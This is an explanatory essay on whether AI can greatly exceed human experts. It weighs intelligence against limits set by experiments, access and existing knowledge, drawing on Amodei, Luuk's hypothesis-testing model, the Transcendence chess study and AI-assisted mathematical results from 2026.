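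Genewein and colleagues list the advantages without sorting them in this way. Copying would greatly help a company that needed a million translators, even if no single translation got better. Each "yes" in the table applies only in domains that meet its condition. More calculation, for example, helps a great deal in chess but not at all in noughts and crosses.

In an earlier Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) looked for a principled argument that AI would stop improving once it matched the most capable humans, and found none. They call this evidence "somewhat anecdotal". They also point out that many superhuman systems use methods quite unlike human thinking, so human limits need not apply to AI.

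Genewein and colleagues have since described a candidate for such an argument, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn mainly from human writing, so they may be unable to form concepts that humans have not already formed. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, where the text contains only the science known before Newton. They consider it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity. If the barrier is real, a single AI system might surpass people only through speed and memory, though large groups of systems could still go further.

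The barrier should matter less inside a bounded domain, because the necessary concepts often already exist. The report itself classes new proofs and the protein structures that the AI system AlphaFold predicted mostly as discoveries within frameworks that people supplied. Shah and colleagues count AlphaFold as superhuman because it predicts protein shapes more accurately than the most capable scientists do.

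### Whether intelligence needs a single scale

Narayanan and Kapoor have another objection to claims about vastly superhuman intelligence. They say intelligence is not well defined, particularly when comparing species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They would rather ask how much power people and machines have to change their surroundings.

The AI Futures Project's favourite answer is a parody, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017). The paper, dated 1 April, gives seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "larger" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Another is that people can stand on each other's shoulders, so human size has no upper bound. A third is that a machine and a human together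 will always be larger than the machine alone.

The AI Futures Project adds its own puzzles about size, such as whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person. We can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Similarly, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew.

The parody works against the idea that comparison is impossible without a single scale, because if one thing is ahead on almost every measure, it hardly matters which measure we choose. It doesn't show whether AI will be that far ahead of people. The joke about a human and a machine together applies only to the version of Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison in which the human team may consult the AI it is competing against, not to the version with simple tools.

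Size is also a misleading model for tasks with a ceiling, even when performance on them can be measured well. A crane can be fifty times as tall as its operator, but if a forecaster's expected Brier score is already close to the irreducible error, no rival with the same information can do much better.

### AIXI, a theoretical upper bound

Genewein and colleagues do use a single scale, at least in theory. The Legg–Hutter score, named after the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the report's authors, averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could simulate. Simpler tasks count for more. In symbols,

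score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in it. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible score.

AIXI treats every program that could be generating its observations as a hypothesis about the world. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight. As observations arrive, AIXI shifts weight towards the programs that predicted them well. It works out which sequence of actions would bring the most long-run reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses, and takes the first action in that sequence. It explores only when it expects to learn something useful.

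Suppose AIXI has seen the sequence 010101. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 20-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. Both fit the data, but AIXI gives the shorter one 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only two hypotheses, AIXI would assign a probability of about 99.9% to the next digit being 0. If the next digit were 1, that would rule out the shorter program and leave only the longer one.

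Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out its full calculation. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need rapidly growing amounts of it for each modest improvement.

AIXI also bounds only average performance. Genewein and colleagues note that it doesn't earn the highest reward in every environment and that a specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark. A program written to play chess could easily beat an AIXI that was still learning the rules. Where outcomes are partly random, even AIXI could not get its expected Brier score below the irreducible error. A best possible general learner exists in theory, but AIXI doesn't quantify how much better than a doctor it would be at reading a scan.

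### What a superintelligence could not do

The DeepMind report says a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It could not send signals faster than light or compute without using energy. It would have to wait for experiments it couldn't simulate accurately, and building things would still take time and materials. Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements would limit what it could predict and control. Some problems would need more computing than it could obtain, and others provably have no general solution.

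These limits are real, but they rarely settle practical questions. Genewein and colleagues say we can't use them to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. In chess, for example, no superintelligence could play provably perfectly, because there are far too many possible games to search, but a program can still play extremely well by approximation. Predicting a practical ceiling would require knowing how good the approximations can get, and Genewein and colleagues suspect that for many problems the only way to learn that is to find the approximations and run them.

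## The case that experiments and access set the limit, not intelligence

AI might reason far better than any expert and still not get much more done. Better reasoning helps only until the work has to wait for something else, such as experimental results, laboratory time or permission to act.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists ask how much more a business would produce with one extra worker if everything else stayed the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, asks the same question about intelligence. The marginal return to intelligence is how much being smarter would help with a particular task over a particular period.

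Amodei guesses at five things that could hold back a very intelligent system:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments one after another because each builds on the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaos limits how far ahead even a very powerful AI could predict.
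- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and an AI that respected the law couldn't skip a clinical trial.
- **Physical laws.** Chips, for example, become unreliable if they hold too many transistors per square centimetre.

Missing data and chaos limit how good an answer can be, because nobody can give a better one until more information arrives. Slow experiments delay the answer without making it worse. Narayanan's example of medicine involves both, since missing findings limit how good treatment can be today and slow trials limit how quickly it can improve.

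Amodei thinks several of these constraints are fixed only in the short run. An intelligent system might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, speed up construction of a bigger particle accelerator, or help reform clinical trials. He therefore expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, although it will never get around physical laws.

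### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei estimates that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run experiments by directing people or laboratory robots.

He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries, because the same few researchers often make several of them and because many came later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

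CRISPR is a good example of a discovery that could have been made from existing knowledge, but it is a success chosen with hindsight. Nobody keeps a list of ideas from the 1980s that looked just as promising and led nowhere, so it is hard to tell how many more such discoveries a smarter reader would find.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found a system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, without needing a new experiment. But Anthropic's experts don't know what the system does, and finding out will presumably take laboratory work.

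Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a hundred years of progress in one year, but he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years. The second pace is at least as fast as the first, but the two views are consistent if some delays are fixed. Suppose each chain of discoveries needs at least three years of experiments, however clever the researchers are. No chain could finish within a year, but thousands of independent chains could run in parallel and finish within ten.

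Clinical trials are the most obvious delay. OpenAI puts their average length at nearly 7.5 years. Amodei blames much of this on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a very large trial. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about one ninth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Better drugs could therefore shorten trials even without a faster way to run them. That wouldn't help much with a drug against ageing, whose full effects take decades to appear, unless researchers found an early sign that reliably predicted them.

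### Why speeding up one stage is not enough

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said he expected AI's effects to be "extremely fast, but not instant". He guessed that coding models were making work 15–20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

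overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI did one sixth of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go 1/(5/6) = 1.2 times as fast, a 20% speed-up. Making the AI smarter would not speed it up further unless the AI could then take on more of the work.

Anthropic wants to make research and development in the life sciences ten times faster, according to SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs* (2026). Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including 7.5 years of trials. If AI made everything except the trials instant, the drug would still take 7.5 years, which is 1.6 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would leave 1.2 years for the whole process, so the trials would have to be shorter too.

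AI may be able to speed up clinical trials, although Anthropic's head of life sciences told SiliconANGLE (2025) that it could not. *Anthropic's new pharma deal targets paperwork, not molecules* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that enrolment, not science, delays up to 80% of trials. Better organisation could reduce the time spent finding patients, but not the time a tumour takes to respond to treatment.

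Amodei's more recent forecasts keep roughly the same timescale. In September 2026 he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The Chinese outlet Jiemian News (2026) reports that his forecast depends on AI being applied at every stage of biomedical research and development. That condition is essential under Amdahl's law. In November he told prospective investors that four diseases could stop being major unsolved problems in under ten years (EconoTimes, *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*). Because this was a sales pitch, it is weaker evidence than the reasoning in his original essay.

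Intelligence still seems to be one of the limits. After working with six drug developers, Anthropic wrote in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it would need to improve Claude further to realise AI's potential in medicine. The company has also set up its own biology laboratory (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026), so it evidently doesn't expect computers alone to be enough.

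### A model of choosing what to test

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, expresses the argument about experiments as a formula in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). He argues against scenarios in which a superintelligent AI invents decisive new technology within days or weeks. He defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at choosing which hypotheses to test when everyone has the same knowledge and computing power.

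An agent in the model faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r is productive. With probability b, it identifies the best hypothesis and tests that one, which always succeeds. Otherwise it picks at random from the whole pool and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of success on each test is therefore

b + (1 − b)r.

Every test takes the same time, so the speed-up from one agent to another is the ratio of their success rates:

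speed-up = (b_high + (1 − b_high)r) / (b_low + (1 − b_low)r).

Luuk calls an agent with b = 0.9 superintelligent and one with b = 0.1 regular. If 5% of the hypotheses are productive, the superintelligent agent succeeds on 90.5% of its tests and the regular agent on 14.5%, so the superintelligent agent is about 6.2 times as fast. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the rates are 95% and 55%, and it is only about 1.7 times as fast.

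| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Tests per success, b = 0.9 | Tests per success, b = 0.1 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 1.1 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 9.6 | 8.6 |

Intelligence matters more when good hypotheses are rare, because an agent that chooses poorly then wastes more tests. As r approaches zero, random picks almost never succeed and the speed-up approaches b_high/b_low, here 0.9/0.1, or 9. Luuk concludes that the more intelligent agent's advantage can't be more than this ratio, however difficult the task.

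### What the simulations found

Luuk also simulated agents working through 100 interconnected hypotheses. The value of confirming one could depend on which others the agent had already confirmed, and some could be tested only after others. In most settings he added useless hypotheses, up to nine for every real one. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical ones. In some settings, approval delays also made ten key tests take much longer.

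He ran each setting 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make every improvement they could find:

| Setting | Regular agent (time units) | Superintelligent agent (time units) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Same, with three useless hypotheses per real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
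| Digital with approval delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Adding useless hypotheses raised the superintelligent agent's speed-up over the regular agent from 1.8 to 7.5, but only by slowing the regular agent. An AI can therefore be much faster than humans and still make slow progress.

An agent that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 time units in the digital setting and 902 in the physical one. The regular agent took about 90 in the digital setting, roughly a tenth of the time that the agent that always chose best needed in the physical one. Most of the difference between the settings comes from Luuk's decision to make physical tests a hundred times slower, although the physical hypotheses also depended on each other more.

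In the digital setting, approval delays added 41 time units for the superintelligent agent and 56 for the regular agent. The delays made the superintelligent agent almost five times slower but the regular agent only 1.6 times slower, because the superintelligent agent needed much less time without them.

### How access limits intelligence

Luuk treats access separately from experiments. He calls it control, meaning everything an agent can do with its permissions, tools and physical access. His formula for real-world impact is

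I × K × C + K × C + C,

where I is intelligence, K is usable knowledge and C is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Take an agent with I = 0.5, K = 0.5 and C = 0.2. Its impact is 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.35. Doubling its intelligence raises this to 0.40, while doubling its control raises it to 0.70.

Luuk's formula doesn't prove that control matters more than intelligence, because it assumes this by including control (C) in every term and intelligence (I) in only one. He describes it as an accounting device, not a measured law. It is most convincing at the extremes, since an agent that can neither act nor communicate will have no impact however clever it is.

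To show how discovery depends on existing knowledge, Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who may have been as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus and the experiments on light that came two thousand years later. Like Sosin's argument about missing facts, this example doesn't show how much people could still infer from what they already know.

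### Where the ninefold cap comes from

Nobody measured the regular agent's b of 0.1. If that agent stands for a human expert, the cap on the superintelligent agent's speed advantage depends entirely on the value chosen for b. With b = 0.5 for the human, the superintelligent agent could be at most 1.8 times faster, and with b = 0.01 it could be up to 90 times faster. Luuk's simulations include much weaker agents, and the superintelligent agent was up to 82 times faster than the weakest of them.

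The claim that the cap holds at any level of difficulty also follows from the definition. In the model, a regular agent has a 0.1 chance of spotting the best hypothesis, whether the pool contains ten hypotheses or ten million. Real experts surely do worse as problems get harder. If a hard problem reduced the human's chance from 0.1 to 0.001 and left the machine's at 0.9, the cap would rise from 9 to 900.

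Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, guesses that a superintelligent AI might be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The lower figure would apply if progress depends mostly on routine work, and the higher one if people regularly miss breakthroughs that they could have found in the available data.

Protein design offers real success rates to compare with the model. For *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic had Claude design small proteins to bind to chosen targets, and outside laboratories tested 1,320 of them. Between 22.6% and 35.1% of the designs bound, depending on the AI model and the set-up, compared with a typical 10–15%. That is roughly 1.5 to 3.5 times as many binders per test, though the typical figure comes from other projects with different targets. Even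 a 100% success rate would be less than three times as high as 35.1%.

The average hides large differences between targets, so a single value of b can't describe the results. On a protein called RBX1, 40% of one Claude model's designs bound, about 11 times the 3.7% rate for entries in a design competition. On another protein, the laboratories confirmed none of Claude's 90 designs.

### Better tests, simulated tests and parallel tests

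Luuk's model assumes that intelligence doesn't affect how long a test takes, and he calls this the model's strongest assumption. A better reasoner could shorten tests in several ways.

An AI could design more informative tests. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds works and nobody has any idea which. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If researchers can mix compounds without spoiling the result, they can test half of them together, keep the half that works, and repeat. This takes 10 tests, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024, so the researchers need about 50 times fewer tests without being any better at guessing. Luuk replies that richer results could add little, because an agent that always chooses correctly already needs close to the minimum number of tests. But that agent already knows what it is looking for, and a real researcher would use informative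 tests to find that out.

AI could also replace some physical tests with simulations. Luuk points out that researchers have to check any new method against reality, which also takes time. He grants that later tests could then be much faster and that his model leaves this out. Suppose a physical test takes 100 hours, a simulated one takes 10, and checking the simulation takes 2,000. A project that needs 10 tests would take 1,000 hours with physical tests and 2,100 with simulation, while one that needs 1,000 tests would take 100,000 hours with physical tests and 12,000 with simulation. This supports Amodei's distinction between the short run and the long run, if the simulation stays accurate for compounds unlike those used to check it.

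Running many tests at once helps less clever researchers most. Suppose a project has ten steps that must happen in order, and each test takes a month. At Luuk's success rates for r = 0.05, a regular researcher testing one hypothesis at a time needs about 69 months, and a superintelligent one needs 11. If the regular researcher has 20 laboratories, each testing a different hypothesis, and the tests succeed independently, at least one test succeeds in about 96% of months and the project takes about 10.5 months. Money can therefore make up for the difference in intelligence here, but the project then takes about 200 tests instead of 11.

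Neither researcher can finish in less than ten months, because the steps have to happen in order. Only a shorter test or a way to skip a step would lower that minimum. This is the strongest part of Luuk's argument, and no objection to his definition of intelligence undermines it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, and better theoretical work could not have replaced the detection.

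### A ceiling on results and a limit on speed

All the agents in Luuk's model end up with about the same results, because the model contains a fixed set of improvements and every agent keeps going until none are left. More intelligent agents only get there sooner. His ninefold cap is therefore a limit on speed and doesn't show how much better an AI's final answer could be.

When time is limited, a faster agent also achieves more. If there is time for only 20 tests, at the success rates above, the superintelligent agent could expect about 18 successes and the regular agent about 3. That difference matters to a patient who needs a treatment this year, even if both agents would eventually find the same one.

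In Anthropic's chemistry experiment, Claude was much faster than a laboratory but almost no more accurate. It analysed the laboratory's raw measurements of a compound and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, while the laboratory reported 96.33%. Claude finished in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement. The instruments took only minutes, and the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for one of the two analyses. Most of the four days was probably spent waiting in a queue, and faster experiments or smarter chemists would not have shortened that wait.

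The protein designs show closer to the reverse. A higher success rate didn't make the results arrive sooner, because the laboratories still took weeks to test the designs. But some of Claude's best designs bound several times more tightly than the best published ones. Better reasoning improved the result itself, which can't happen in Luuk's model.

Slow experiments matter least in fields like mathematics, where checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. Luuk accepts that trial and error can also be very fast in software. Answering questions from a fixed set of documents also requires no experiments, so an AI's advantage there depends on how much experts have missed in those documents.

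## Does a finite body of knowledge limit what can be drawn from it?

If research in a field has stopped and the best experts know everything in the textbooks, an AI that has read the same books can't outperform them at recall. On an exam about which muscles each nerve supplies, for example, every answer is in the textbooks, so an expert who has learned them will score 100%.

Inference is different, because facts can have consequences that nobody has written down. Anyone who can multiply knows enough to find the two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633, but still has to find them. (They are 89 and 97.)

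Noah Smith suggests in Noahpinion that if intelligence is the ability to extract information from data, even a model with infinite computing power would run out of information to extract. This is right in a technical sense. For example, the factors of 8,633 add no information because the number already determines them. But people who haven't worked out the factors can't use them. Experts may therefore have a lot left to learn from data they already have.

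### Why a few axioms have endless consequences

Mathematicians start from axioms, which are statements they accept without proof. The usual axioms for whole numbers fit on a page, but they imply infinitely many theorems. Most of these are as uninteresting as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, but they also include the theorem that there is no largest prime number.

No formula can give a general limit on how hard these theorems are to prove. Suppose one could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. A computer could then check every string of symbols up to that length, and if none was a valid proof, the statement would have no proof. But in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Any formula a computer can calculate will therefore set the limit too low for some theorems,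 and even a short statement can need an extremely long proof.

A better mathematician will therefore never run out of theorems to find, although this doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are worth finding.

Long chains of inference work less well outside mathematics because the premises are less certain. A valid proof remains reliable however many steps it has. But if each step in a biological argument independently has a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step argument has a 60% chance of being right and a fifty-step one has an 8% chance. Biologists therefore have to run an experiment every few steps, so the limits on experiments also restrict how far they can get by reasoning.

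### Discoveries hidden in published papers

Even a short chain of inference can go unnoticed for years. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson compared two groups of medical papers. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. The other reported that people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, which apparently nobody had suggested in print. A small controlled trial in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's, but not in those whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

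Swanson's inference had only two steps, and both had already been published. The difficulty was knowing which papers to combine. A million findings make about 500 billion pairs, far more than any research team could consider. An AI could examine many more pairs than people can, but it would also need good judgement, since most pairs yield nothing useful. The inference also only made fish oil worth testing, and it took a trial to find out which patients benefited.

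A mathematical discovery of this kind needs no trial. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, said the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that the solution should not be credited to any human. People had published the results the model used without seeing that together they settled the question.

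### How an imitator can beat its teachers

Language models first learn by predicting what people have written, but *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) describes several ways they can outperform those people. The simplest is to average out people's mistakes.

Suppose eleven experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability of this is

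sum over k from 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k) ≈ 0.92,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from eleven. An AI that had learned to give the most common answer would be right 92% of the time, although none of its teachers does better than 70%.

Shared mistakes reduce the gain, as they do with averaged forecasts. In the table below, each expert is still right 70% of the time overall, but all of them are wrong together on some questions and make independent mistakes on the rest.

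| Share of questions that all the experts get wrong | How often a majority of eleven is right | The most that any number of experts could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 100% |
| 10% | 88% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |

Voting lowers accuracy on questions that most experts get wrong. If each expert has a 30% chance of being right, a majority vote of eleven will be right about 8% of the time. This makes voting a poor way to settle the hardest questions in a field, where only a few people may have the right idea.

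### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this kind of averaging on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained small language models to predict the next move. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The training data contained the written moves and the result of each game, but not the board, the rules or any indication of which players were better. Zhang and colleagues then rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels.

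The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how often a model picks its less likely moves. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, it plays them in those proportions. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. At temperatures close to zero, it nearly always plays the most likely move.

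At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator plays like a randomly chosen player from its training data, so on average it can't beat the best of them. At a temperature near zero, it plays the move most of them favor, as if they had voted. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. Under the Elo formula, that rating gives an expected score of about 0.95 against a player rated 1,000.

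Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at an important moment, but they blunder in different ways, so the most popular move tends to avoid the mistake.

The third model did no better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that players rated up to 1,500 make more similar choices, and they found less variety in those players' moves in common positions. This fits the calculation about shared mistakes. The experiment was also well below expert level, since 1,500 is an ordinary amateur rating. Zhang and colleagues say their experiment offers no evidence that a model could devise solutions that a human expert could not.

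### Combining specialists

An imitator can gain much more from experts who know different things. Suppose ten specialists each know one tenth of a subject perfectly and guess the rest from four options. Each scores 10% + 90% × 1/4 = 32.5%. On any question, one specialist knows the answer and nine guess, so across many answers the right option gets 32.5% of the votes and each wrong option gets 22.5%. An AI that always chose the most common answer would score 100%.

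Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, but it depends on the guesses being spread evenly. If the nine non-specialists share a popular misconception, they will outvote the one who knows. Cunningham points out that written text partly avoids this problem because people tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts text about fish is mostly predicting what people who study fish write. The same method works badly for conspiracy theories, where the most eager writers are often the least accurate.

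Cunningham's strictest standard for superhuman performance compares an AI with the best answer any human gave to each question. Epoch AI measured something close to this in a competition at MIT, where about forty strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 difficult problems. The average team solved 19% of them, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, solved 22%, more than the average team, but it solved no problem that every team had missed. Epoch AI notes that the combined score favors the humans, because they had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one.

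An AI could also find patterns that people recorded in its training data without noticing. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle unknown to astronomers. If asked where Venus would be on 16 June, the model might give the same wrong answer as an astronomer, but if given the start of an observation from that date to complete, it might continue the pattern in the records and be right. He knew of no clear example of a language model doing this.

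### Searching further and checking the results

Averaging and combining both start from answers people have given, but an AI that can check its own answers doesn't need anyone to have already found the right one.

If a system has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%. This helps only if something can pick out a correct solution from nearly 3,000 wrong ones. In mathematics, a program that checks proofs can do this, which is a large part of why extra computing power is so useful there. In medicine, a researcher with 3,000 plausible treatments and no way to test them is hardly closer to a cure than one with a single guess.

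Developers can also train the system on the attempts that passed the checker. If this raised its chance of success from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, 300 attempts would be about as likely to produce a success as 3,000 were before, and problems that were out of reach would become practical to try. The system starts from human examples, but the checker determines what counts as success, so the skill of the people who produced those examples no longer sets the limit.

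People can sometimes do the checking, because recognising good work is often easier than producing it. Cunningham describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on human ratings of summaries. Readers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 70% of the time. He cautions that the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. This kind of training also can't teach a model to make improvements that the raters don't notice.

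### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics provides the best evidence that experts can leave much undiscovered in a field with fixed rules. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how it stretches space around each point. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a map whose determinant is never zero can be reversed near any given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the entire map.

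On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard University, announced a counterexample that he had found with the help of Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reported. The map takes three numbers x, y and z to

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) lists three inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), that all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second input, f₃ = 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The map has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point to three places.

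Checking those outputs takes a few minutes of school algebra, but nobody had found such a map in 87 years. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

Known mathematics was enough to explain the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that one mathematician had an infinite family of counterexamples by the next day, and that another had a geometric explanation within four days, based on the tangent lines of a plane curve. Someone else used AI to find a different geometric explanation, according to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026). Van den Essen, who had published a book on the conjecture in 2000, later gave a simpler route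 to a counterexample in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). Experts therefore had the tools but had missed what they could do with them. The conjecture is still open for maps with two variables.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that in September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the Millennium problems, a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University professor who had been working with him on a rival proof, announced a stronger solution.

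### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed where a certain function equals zero, a conjecture now called the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians use the locations of those zeros to estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, without requiring anyone to understand the argument. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separate checking programs accepted the proof.

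It is harder to say how much of the proof is new. Williams quotes Terence Tao's remark in March that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the problem required a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to new ideas in it, but Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether those ideas will be useful elsewhere. On this evidence, the proof needed both existing mathematics and new ideas, whereas the Jacobian counterexample needed only familiar mathematics.

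The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone. Quanta Magazine observes that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas Torres notes that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

An unsolved problem also shows only what people haven't done yet. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and people might eventually have found one without AI. Alessandro Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, although readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours of its release. The results therefore establish that AI has a large lead over today's mathematicians, partly in speed, but they don't show that any of these theorems was permanently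 beyond human reach.

Other fields may not have as much left to discover as mathematics. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. In mathematics, the premises are certain and results can be checked automatically, and few professions have both advantages. Software comes fairly close when programmers can state exactly what a program should do. Medicine has neither, so an AI may find many more links like Swanson's without being able to tell which are true.

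### Why knowledge tests run out

A test with a fixed answer key would not measure any of this headroom. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the models described earlier had at most 15 points left to gain. A model that can prove a famous conjecture may get the same score as one that can only answer exam questions.

The same thing happened with MATH, a set of competition problems. According to Cunningham, a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best models had reached 84% by 2023. Even a perfect score would beat the medallist by only ten points, so the test had little room left to measure progress before AI had done any notable research in mathematics. Cunningham adds that models have been reaching the top of new tests faster and faster.

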